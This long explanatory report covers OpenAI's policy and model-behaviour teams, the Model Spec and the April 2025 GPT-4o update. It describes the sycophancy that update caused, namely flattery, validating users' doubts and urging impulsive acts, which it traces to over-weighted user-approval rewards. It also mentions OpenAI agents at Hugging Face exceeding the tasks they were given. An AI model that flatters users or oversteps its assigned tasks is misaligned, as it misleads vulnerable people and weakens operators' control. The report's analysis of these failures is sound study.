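Platformer first reported on 11 February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team "in recent weeks" and moved its employees to other teams. In OpenAI's policy newsletter that same day, Achiam introduced himself as chief futurist. He mentioned that he had most recently been Head of Mission Alignment, but not that the team had closed.

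OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company, according to Data Phoenix. That could well be true, but it does not explain why, 16 months later, OpenAI no longer needed a function that Altman had set up to report directly to him. A spokesperson said the members had moved to different roles doing similar work but did not name the roles, so it is hard to know what "similar" means. A job in communications would be similar work for someone who had explained the mission to the public, but not for someone who had studied new kinds of risk. Because the members went to several teams, the change was a dissolution rather than a merger.

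### The chief futurist

Achiam's own work was the part that most clearly continued. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he said his goal was to support the mission by studying how the world will change in response to "AI, AGI, and beyond". He wanted to work out early what could go wrong, so that scientists and policymakers could begin to address it, and to notice what was going well and speed it up. Jason Pruet, a physicist who had spent his career in the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community, joined him.

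Achiam's job description no longer included culture. He still said he wanted to argue for the public interest inside OpenAI, but his new title implied a focus on the outside world and the long term. He called the role "novel and experimental".

Achiam and Pruet planned to focus on two subjects. One was the unexpected ways AI might interact with world events and other sciences. Achiam cited the web as a precedent. It brought online shopping, but it also let people download designs for 3D-printed guns and gave private firms satellite images that only militaries could get before. The other subject was test-time compute, the processing power a model uses while it works on an answer. With more of it, a model can explore and compare more possibilities, and it often does better on hard problems.

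In his February talk, Achiam discussed what this might mean for relations between states. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead will nearly always beat one that looks five ahead. Similarly, he argued, a country with far more computing power than its rival will probably have AI systems that find better strategies, so every country has an incentive to match or exceed its rivals' computing power. But a country that pulls too far ahead will frighten the others. He compared the situation with the 1950s and 1960s, when strategists had to learn how to calm a crisis between nuclear powers, and called for similar research on "off ramps" for AI.

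The argument relies heavily on the comparison with chess, but international politics is not enough like chess to support it. Chess players can see the whole board and know all the rules, whereas governments have to guess at their rivals' intentions, and if their information is bad, thinking longer may only make their mistakes more elaborate. Achiam partly allowed for this, saying that extra thinking helps with some questions and not others, and that developers still had research to do before models could make good use of very long thinking times. His conclusion that states need research on de-escalation holds even if the advantage from computing power is modest, because governments may act on their fear of it anyway.

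Achiam wrote the security paper with Pruet, Makanju, Jonathan Reiber and others at OpenAI. Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, summarised it in the same newsletter as his introduction. Some experts expect gradual progress and others sudden jumps, she wrote, and this uncertainty is itself a danger because it makes governments more likely to misjudge one another. Baker connected the paper with what OpenAI calls "capability overhang", the gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions use them for. If one country closes that gap quickly, the balance of power may shift before anybody has planned for it. She concluded that governments should not wait for certainty before they adapt. There is a reasonable case for that advice, but it also suits OpenAI's commercial interests, since the company sells AI.

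Achiam hoped that he and Pruet would publish a substantial piece about every two weeks, each exploring a possible long-term effect of AI on society, the economy, science or security. There is little sign that the series started. His public work was mostly speaking. After the February event, he appeared at another, which OpenAI (2026) posted in April, with Altman and the OpenAI researcher Adrien Ecoffet. He also recorded an interview about cyberattacks and AGI.

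Achiam's public statements on AGI changed quickly. In February he said that current systems might not differ much from AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, and that within a couple of years people would look back and see that "we crossed the threshold at some point". In *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), the interview on cyberattacks, he argued that society may already have crossed it without fully noticing. He also told the February audience that faster economic change might call for new or larger social safety nets, because workers and firms may not adapt as quickly as AI improves. OpenAI's economists have tended to be less cautious.

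Achiam announced on 8 July 2026 that he would leave on the 24th, less than six months after taking the job. According to a Chinese news report, 秦 (2026), *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*, he said he had no particular reason, but had been thinking about leaving for a long time and felt the moment was right. He also wrote that the world had now glimpsed what people in the AI labs had known about, so he could work for the mission outside the labs. Brundage had said something similar about where he could do most good, but Achiam did not repeat Brundage's complaint about limits on publishing. Achiam hoped for a world in which meeting everyone's basic needs would no longer be a problem, and ended with a wish for safe AGI.

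Earlier in the year, Achiam had testified in Musk's lawsuit that Musk once called him a jackass in front of colleagues during an argument about AI safety. Several of those colleagues thanked him afterwards, including Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, and he received a golden statue of a donkey inscribed with a message to keep being a jackass for safety. The argument took place in OpenAI's early years, well before Achiam had a title that invited him to raise objections, so his willingness to speak up in October 2025 probably came more from his character than from his post.

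OpenAI had not announced a successor when 秦 wrote, but Achiam had given notice two days after the head of a new policy team started work.

### Strategic Futures

Dean Ball joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead Strategic Futures. He had been a senior AI adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He was known for *Hyperdimensional*, a newsletter in which he often criticised AI companies and government. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* reports that he would work on OpenAI's policy for frontier AI and on the company's internal governance.

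Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that the team's remit covers catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement (AI systems that help build better AI systems, which then do the same), AI's effects on the labour market, and relations between AI labs, governments and society. The team drafts public proposals, such as proposals for legislation, and helps shape the rules OpenAI sets for itself. It is small, reports to Kwon, and works with technical staff, lawyers, the policy teams, the company's leadership and Preparedness. OpenAI has since split up Preparedness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

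Ball put particular weight on internal governance. He had come to believe that the labs would shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important decisions about governing frontier AI, and that he could not understand those decisions properly from outside. After six years at OpenAI, Brundage had concluded nearly the opposite, that he could now do more from outside. The two views do not strictly conflict, because Ball was talking about his own career and accepted that other people could do good policy work elsewhere.

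The AGI Readiness team, led by Brundage, had already covered most of this remit, including regulation, extreme risks and the economics of AI. Brundage had also advised the company's executives and board, whereas Ball mentions only the executives. Recursive self-improvement is the clearest addition, which makes sense now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research. The remit's work on labour overlaps with that of OpenAI's economists, who still work under Chatterji in Lehane's department.

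The overlap with Mission Alignment is smaller. Both teams dealt with AI's effects on security and society, and 秦 reports that Achiam had worked with Lehane on regulation that would fit the company's mission. But Ball's description of his team doesn't include the job Altman gave Achiam, which was making sure the company's culture suits its mission. The closest item is internal governance, which can mean deciding who must approve a risky release. A company can have good rules for that and still act against its mission in other ways, such as by sending a sheriff's deputy to a critic's door.

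The reporting line has also changed. In his original job, Achiam reported directly to Altman. Ball reports to Kwon, who publicly defended the subpoenas that Achiam criticised. A similar objection from a member of Strategic Futures would now normally go to Kwon first. Kwon seems to want some disagreement, at least on policy. He told Axios that he and Ball would not always agree and that OpenAI would be better for having Ball "pressure-test and shape our thinking".

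Ball negotiated more freedom to write than Brundage felt he had. Nobody at OpenAI approves or edits what he publishes in his newsletter, on X or in a forthcoming book, and he wrote that he would have refused the job otherwise. He accepted some limits, such as those on lawsuits, future products and confidential plans. He also expected to adjust his tone to his new position, as he had in government, but said this would be his choice. The agreement covers Ball's personal writing, and he did not say whether the same terms apply to his staff or the team's research papers.

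The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) raised a different concern about independence. OpenAI had just hired Dean Ball, who helped write federal AI policy, while preparing to sell shares to the public, which blurs the line between making the rules and profiting from them. Ball remains a fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank whose leaders, Graves and Bodach (2026), welcomed the move in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* as an expansion of their relationship with him. This doesn't make his arguments wrong, but readers who find his work through the think tank should know that OpenAI employs him.

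### What Strategic Futures has published

On 20 August 2026, the team started a blog called Intelligence Age, a phrase Achiam had also used for the period ahead. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wrote that the team wants to work out how to restructure a free society so that individuals keep their rights and agency once AI has transformed it. He considers the concentration of power the largest long-run risk from AI. Campbell testified that AGI Readiness had also worried about the concentration of power.

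Ball argues that even harsh rulers have always depended on the cooperation of a great many people. They needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to administer the country, and workers willing to be taxed to pay for it all. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, software could replace most of the officials, and data centres could produce the taxable wealth. The public would then have little left to bargain with. Elections might continue and constitutions might still promise freedom, but governments would no longer have a reason to honour either.

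Ball wants a balance in which no company, government or small group can dominate the rest, a model he took from the American founders, who set ambitious people and institutions to check one another. He does not think spreading AI as widely as possible is the answer, because a world in which any malicious person can easily harm millions is not free either. He listed several principles for the team, including that individuals should keep their autonomy even if that means somewhat less security and growth, and that collective action should be confined to a small class of serious risks. He also listed the principles that AI actions that could injure bystanders or damage their property should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, and that people should be able to use AI anonymously in many settings. Ball admits that the principles are in tension. For example, a system that can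 always find the person responsible must be able to identify anonymous users at least some of the time, and he has not yet said who would hold that power.

In his essay, Ball cited a recent incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI agents can exceed their assigned tasks in ways their operators never authorised. He did not mention that the agents were OpenAI's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), a report on a lecture he gave that October, did mention it. Many of his readers probably knew already, but one might have expected a team whose remit includes OpenAI's internal governance to discuss the company's part in the incident.

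OpenAI published Ball's Harvard lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). Ball said that people in the AI industry broadly expect machines to end up running companies and governments, and that they accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He said he despised this consensus. As his main evidence against it, he argued that anyone who held this view five or ten years ago and heard what today's systems can do would have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

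That is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about how fast AI will displace people. It is less useful for predicting where the process ends, and Ball's own August essay depends on the possibility that machines will eventually replace most of the labour on which political power rests. According to The Harvard Crimson, he conceded in the lecture that if companies run by AI begin to beat those run by people, liberal societies may have to give up many of their basic principles. He also predicted that governments would build much of frontier AI governance in the middle of crises. If he is right, his team will have to do its long-range thinking before those crises begin.

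In an interview with Berruezo (2026), *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, Ball rejected thinking of AI as a race, as Brundage had. He did so while serving as an OpenAI executive, which suggests he has real latitude. A harder test would be publicly disagreeing with a particular OpenAI decision, as Achiam did in 2025.

Ball's freedom makes his writing a less reliable guide to what OpenAI will do, because posts on Intelligence Age generally give only their authors' views and don't commit the company to any principle. On 30 November, 12 days after Ball's essay, Altman and Brockman published an OpenAI statement on a similar theme. *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Strategic Futures may have helped shape the statement, since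 advising the leadership on such questions is part of its job, but Ball's name does not appear on it.

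## How did the Model Behavior team shape what ChatGPT says?

The Model Behavior team worked directly on ChatGPT, while AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment mostly produced advice and research. It contributed to every OpenAI model from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Joanne Jang, who founded and led the team, had earlier worked on the image generator DALL-E 2. The team had about 14 researchers when OpenAI merged it into the post-training group in August 2025, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025), a summary of a TechCrunch report on an internal memo.

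The Model Behavior team helped make ChatGPT, once cautious and robotic, sound warm and friendly, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. TechBriefly reports that the team also worked on sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests), political bias, and OpenAI's position on AI consciousness.

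All of these subjects appear in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Jang started the project in 2024 with the OpenAI cofounder John Schulman, according to StationLM's *OpenAI Podcast*, a summary of an interview. Many other people have since written parts of the Spec, so it only partly reflects what Jang's team thought.

### Politics and consciousness

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (11 April 2025 version) includes the example of a user who asks whether the assistant prefers the current or the former president. The approved reply takes no side and offers to discuss both presidents' policies. In one of the rejected replies, the assistant likes whichever president the user likes, which is politically biased and sycophantic. Balance is only the default, however, and a user who is tired of hearing both sides can have the assistant frame things from the user's perspective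 for the rest of the conversation. A one-sided answer from ChatGPT may therefore be a fault in its training or what the user asked for.

Under the Spec, the assistant should not claim confidently that it is or isn't conscious. It should explain that people disagree about what consciousness is and that nobody has a reliable test for it. OpenAI calls this a practical choice that reflects the current scientific consensus.

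Jang gave her reasons in an essay, *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, which separates whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems. She argues that science can't settle whether a model is conscious without clear tests, but that social scientists can study how conscious it seems, and that this impression already affects people's well-being. How alive a model seems depends a lot on post-training, including which answers OpenAI reinforces and what tone it prefers. If developers shape a model to appear conscious, it might pass virtually any test. By the same reasoning, a model's denial that it is conscious is weak evidence, because developers can train it to say that.

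Jang wanted ChatGPT to be warm without suggesting that it has an inner life. In her view, it can reply "I'm doing well" to a polite question, because that is ordinary small talk, but it should not have an invented past, romantic interests or a fear of death. Some readers who felt close to ChatGPT objected. One commented that people in such relationships are not confused about what they are talking to, and that if the model is just code, OpenAI should let it run as designed. The first point may well be true of many users. But any training gives a chatbot a personality, so there is no natural one for OpenAI to leave alone.

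OpenAI knew about such attachments before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 its safety and policy researchers looked into Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to let people create chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research then, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

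### The rule against sycophancy

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and a much longer, 63-page version in February 2025. Reducing sycophancy was already one of its aims, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* noted in its headline.

Each instruction in the Spec has a level of authority. Platform rules, most of which are prohibitions, apply to everyone. Instructions from developers who build products on OpenAI's models rank below them, followed by instructions from users. Guidelines rank last, and context alone can override them. For instance, a user who asks the assistant to speak like a realistic pirate has implicitly agreed to some swearing.

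The rule against sycophancy is a user-level default, so it applies unless a developer or user explicitly asks for something else. The facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question. When users want criticism of their work, the assistant should act as a "firm sounding board" rather than just praising it.

One of the Spec's examples is a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room at 10:30 pm. Both sample replies are friendly and praise the poem's details. The rejected reply fails because it does not mention that the poem departs from the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. This kind of sycophancy is hard to detect because the reply contains no false statements.

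OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes the document. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from many departments approve the final version. The writers usually aim for behaviour zero to three months ahead of current models. They write mainly for human readers, and describe the behaviour they want but not how to train models to produce it.

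### From a written rule to a trained habit

OpenAI has to take several steps to make ChatGPT criticise people's work honestly, because writing a rule does not change how a model behaves.

1. Staff write the rule and add sample replies that show where the boundary lies.
2. Trainers collect example conversations with ideal answers, which people or existing models have written. The pre-trained model, which has so far learned only to continue text, learns to imitate them. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning.
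3. People, or other models with written criteria, rate different answers to the same question. A rater might prefer a reply that points out the main flaw in a business plan to one that only praises it.
4. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these ratings to predict how highly a rater would score a new answer. Developers need it because the next step produces far more answers than people could read.
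5. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers to a large number of prompts and the reward model scores them, often alongside other reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
6. Staff test the new model on fixed sets of questions, try it out by hand, and run trials with a small number of users.
7. The company reviews the results and decides whether to launch.

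The ratings and the reward model are standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rest of the process as of that spring. OpenAI combined several reward signals for whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users liked it. When these signals conflict, their relative weights determine what the model learns.

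Training does not always make a model follow the Spec, and OpenAI lists several reasons. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new setting. Jang admitted in her essay that when users asked ChatGPT whether it was conscious, it often just said no, although the Spec required a more open answer.

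Tests are supposed to find these mismatches. OpenAI released a first set of test prompts with the February 2025 Spec (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). A year later, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a fuller set of 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Spec. A grading model reads the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what counts as compliance, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It scores each answer five times, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o, the model involved in the April 2025 failure, passed 72% of the time, while GPT-5 Thinking passed 89%.

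Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the test does not weight prompts by importance. They also measured older models against rules that OpenAI had written or changed after training them. GPT-5 Thinking, which got the highest score, was also the grader, so it marked its own answers. Still, Guo and Wolfe checked the grading notes against human judgements, and a gap of 17 percentage points probably reflects some real improvement.

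### Between alignment and product design

The Model Behavior team's role is clearest at the start and end of this process. Jang helped start the Spec, and the team tried out new models by hand before launch. The team probably also did some of the training work in between, since it contributed to so many models, but OpenAI's published accounts do not identify who chose the example answers or set the reward weights.

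Some of the team's work was product design. Nobody can prove how warm a chatbot should be, and users' preferences differ, so asking customers what they like is a sensible way to settle such questions. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model was less sycophantic, but many users found it cold. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o and made GPT-5 friendlier. Later it let customers choose among personalities such as "candid" and "quirky".

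It is a poor way to deal with sycophancy because customers' approval is part of the cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who rate them to make their answers look better without being better. This is an example of a broader problem that worries alignment researchers. Developers can't directly reward what they want, so they reward something that usually goes along with it, and the model learns to produce that instead. A researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

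In practice, design and alignment are hard to separate. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* cites a July 2025 Oxford Internet Institute paper that found that training language models to be warmer made them less reliable. A designer who only wants a friendlier tone may therefore end up with a model that is wrong more often. At OpenAI in April 2025, noticing this kind of problem was partly the Model Behavior team's job.

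### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April 2025 update. OpenAI had begun to track how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, when some researchers saw no reason to care about this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

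Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given a new version with those of other users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

The offline tests, including those of behaviour, also looked good. These tests use fixed questions instead of live users. But none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch specifically measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but had not yet turned that work into launch tests. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

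The user trials could not make up for the missing test. People often enjoy flattery, so users may have preferred HH's answers because they were better or only because they were more pleasing. The return rate has the same weakness. OpenAI had some reason to know this. In late 2024, its safety researchers had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily and a survey of more than 4,000 users. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely people may use it more, but it is a good reason not to treat frequent use as a sign that users are doing well.

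OpenAI informally called the last check a "vibe check". Experienced staff who knew the Model Spec well talked to the new model at length, looking for problems that the other tests might miss. The Model Behavior team ran it, and one of its members told the Times that the team thought HH felt off.

OpenAI and the newspaper disagree about how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be accurate if OpenAI did not count a Slack discussion as an explicit flag, but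 excessive validation is sycophancy even if the testers did not call it that.

In both accounts, OpenAI heard some kind of warning before the launch and went ahead. It had to weigh the impressions of a few people against good test results, and it chose to launch because users in the trial had liked the model. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The vibe check was meant to catch faults that the other tests could not detect, so good results on those tests were a weak reason to overrule it. Still, the choice was not absurd, since experts can be wrong about what users need and may object to a harmless change in tone.

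### Launch and rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one user jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

More seriously, OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, told Fortune (2025) that people might make important life decisions based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites the update as an example of the gap between those rules and how models behave.

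By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem without new training. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Altman wrote on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and would hopefully be finished for paying users later that day, Fortune reported.

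OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that same day. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison (2025) found this "relatively thin". He much preferred the second post-mortem, on 2 May, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service outage.

### Why the training went wrong

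In its second post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

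An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give either an honest reply or a flattering one. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on user approval. The flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is the main reward plus *w* times approval, where *w* is the weight that the developers give to approval:

- honest reply: 0.8 + 0.3*w*
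- flattering reply: 0.6 + 0.9*w*

The flattering reply wins when 0.6*w* is greater than 0.2, which means when *w* exceeds 1/3.

| Weight on approval (*w*) | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honest |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 | Honest |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | Flattering |

Only the weight changes from row to row, while the two replies and the users' opinions of them stay the same. When the weight is above 1/3, each round of training makes flattery more likely. In real training this threshold would differ from prompt to prompt, so a model would become more sycophantic in some conversations before others.

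Testing each change separately may not be enough, as the same numbers show. If one change sets *w* at 0.25, the honest reply still scores higher, by 0.875 to 0.825. If another change multiplies the main reward by 0.7 while approval is left out, the honest reply again scores higher, by 0.56 to 0.42. But if the developers make both changes, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.645 to 0.635. OpenAI often tested adjustments independently before combining them, and it said that each of the April changes had looked beneficial individually.

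Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked, but OpenAI called its own findings an early assessment and said that several changes "may have played a part". For example, it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. The feedback reward is the best-supported cause, but OpenAI did not publish the weights or any experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

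### What OpenAI restored and what it promised

The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI described the version it restored, a late-March update known as GG, as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. OpenAI could not remove the unwanted personality without losing those improvements or training the model again.

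The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these crises. GG was the default for much longer, but the count does not show how many crises sycophancy caused.

In its two post-mortems, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, improve its user trials, and measure more broadly whether models follow the Spec. In some cases it would let volunteers try an update before everyone else. It would also give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and let users choose from several default personalities, since a single one could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle,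 and it now promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

The promise that mattered most for the Model Behavior team was that OpenAI would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to stop one. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harms by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for faults such as deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI now said it would block a launch on expert judgement even when user trials looked good. It did not specify which team would give the approval.

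## What changed when Model Behavior was merged into post-training?

The Model Behavior team, which had warned that HH felt off, was an obvious candidate to give that approval. Less than four months after making the promise, OpenAI merged the team into its post-training group. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in an August 2025 memo, which TechCrunch first reported, it was time to bring the team's work closer to core model development. The researchers began reporting to post-training lead Max Schwarzer, and Joanne Jang left the team to start a new group. TechBriefly reported that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the changes.

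Model Behavior's researchers moved together into a group that already did related work, which made the change a merger. Rosie Campbell and her colleagues on AGI Readiness, by contrast, had to look for new jobs inside the company. But Model Behavior's founder left the team during the merger, and OpenAI has not said how many of the team's roughly 14 researchers stayed.

### The launch of GPT-5

Chen's reasoning fits what OpenAI had just done with GPT-5, which it released on 7 August. In April the company had first tried to curb GPT-4o's flattery by editing the system prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than post-training does. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training.

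On a fixed set of conversations scored for sycophancy, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, the fast version gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. The trials are better evidence because a model trained against a sycophancy score may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring detects, and would then also do well on a test that uses the same scoring.

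OpenAI achieved all this before the merger could have had any effect. That weakens the argument that behaviour researchers had to join post-training to influence it, but supports Chen's view that behaviour work has the most effect during training.

The memo also came in the same month that users complained that GPT-5 was cold and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o. The complaints may have convinced OpenAI's leaders that personality was too important to leave to a small separate team, but there is no public evidence that they caused the move. The two may equally be unrelated, since Chen's stated reason would have applied just as well a year earlier.

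### What a new reporting line can change

Post-training staff control the example data, the rewards and the training runs. A behaviour researcher on another team needs their cooperation to change any of these, and can less easily raise a problem before a run begins than a researcher in the same group. In April 2025 the Model Behavior team gave its warning at the end, when OpenAI's main options were to launch HH or give up the improvements that came with it.

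The drawback is that a single manager weighs behaviour against everything else post-training is supposed to improve. Suppose a change makes a model less flattering but slightly worse at coding. Two separate teams might take the disagreement to a senior executive, who would hear both sides. Inside one group, the manager can settle it without anyone higher up learning of the conflict. This saves time, but the result depends heavily on the manager's judgement and on what the company rewards the manager for.

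A group that both trains and tests a model can quickly start measuring a newly discovered fault and then use that measurement as a reward in training, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. But the group also has an interest in the model scoring well, so it helps if someone outside it runs some of the tests.

Even before the merger, the team may have had less power to object than its independence suggests. It had its own leader in April 2025, and OpenAI launched HH anyway. The Next Web reports that critics raised the issue of independence in July 2026, when Chen made a similar case for placing other safety work inside research.

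### Who does the work now

The new reporting line soon changed again. In March 2026 Schwarzer announced he was leaving for Anthropic, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026). He wanted to return to hands-on research in reinforcement learning and wrote that his team was "set up to succeed going forward without me". Post-training had already had a change of leader in 2024, when Liam Fedus replaced Barret Zoph, according to McKay's *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs*. By mid-2026 OpenAI had a Post-training Frontiers team, and The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* names Dubois as its co-lead. Dubois may not oversee the behaviour researchers, because OpenAI also has an Agent Post-Training group that includes a Personality team.

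That team is the clearest successor to Model Behavior. In a September 2026 job advert, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, OpenAI says it uses "personality" to mean much more than writing style or likability. It covers whether an agent understands what a user is trying to do, asks useful questions, handles disagreement honestly and takes the initiative at the right moments. The team trains the models behind ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the service for outside developers.

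The advert fits Chen's promise that the work would be close to model development. Members of the Personality team can turn judgements about a model's manner into tests, improve the reward models, and work with the pre-training teams on a model's earliest training data. They take projects from noticing a subtle fault through to launch. The pay also suggests that OpenAI values the work. A nearly identical advert from June, *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality*, offered $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity, and by September the range was $380,000 to $500,000.

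The emphasis has shifted from a chatbot's character to an agent's skill as a colleague. OpenAI's advert does not mention the Model Spec, or sycophancy, political bias and AI consciousness, which were among the main subjects of Jang's team. It does mention honest disagreement, which covers part of sycophancy. An advert doesn't list all of a team's duties, and other teams may have taken on the missing subjects.

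One of the listed tasks is to study which behaviours lead to trust, satisfaction, "continued use" and successful outcomes. In its account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says the document commits it to training models for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Studying continued use is compatible with that commitment if people keep using an agent because it does good work. But users' return rate was also one of the measures that favoured HH. It is a safer guide for a coding agent, whose users can check whether the program runs, than for a chatbot that people ask for marriage advice.

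The Model Spec does not appear to belong to the Personality team or to any other single team. According to StationLM, Jason Wolfe, a researcher on OpenAI's Alignment team, discussed it on the company's podcast. He also co-wrote the test of how well models follow it. OpenAI argues that changes need approval from many departments because nobody can keep track of all the desired behaviour, the training process and the consequences. This arrangement has probably protected the Spec from the reorganisation, since the document never depended on Jang's team alone. It also means no single team is accountable when a model ignores the rules.

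### Jang and OAI Labs

Jang's new research group, OAI Labs, was to invent and prototype new interfaces for people to collaborate with AI. It was still hiring in February 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that Riley Walz would join. Walz was known for online projects such as a live map of San Francisco's parking enforcement officers.

Jang may since have left OpenAI. The website Prometheus Root lists a 2026 podcast episode whose title includes "Joanne Jang Leaves OpenAI", but its profile of her describes her as still looking after the Model Spec, so the profile is a poor guide to her current job. It is also unclear what OAI Labs has built or whether it still exists.

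### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how one behaviour problem arose and spread after the merger. The models had a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, which became noticeable with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users were complaining that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of the word had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

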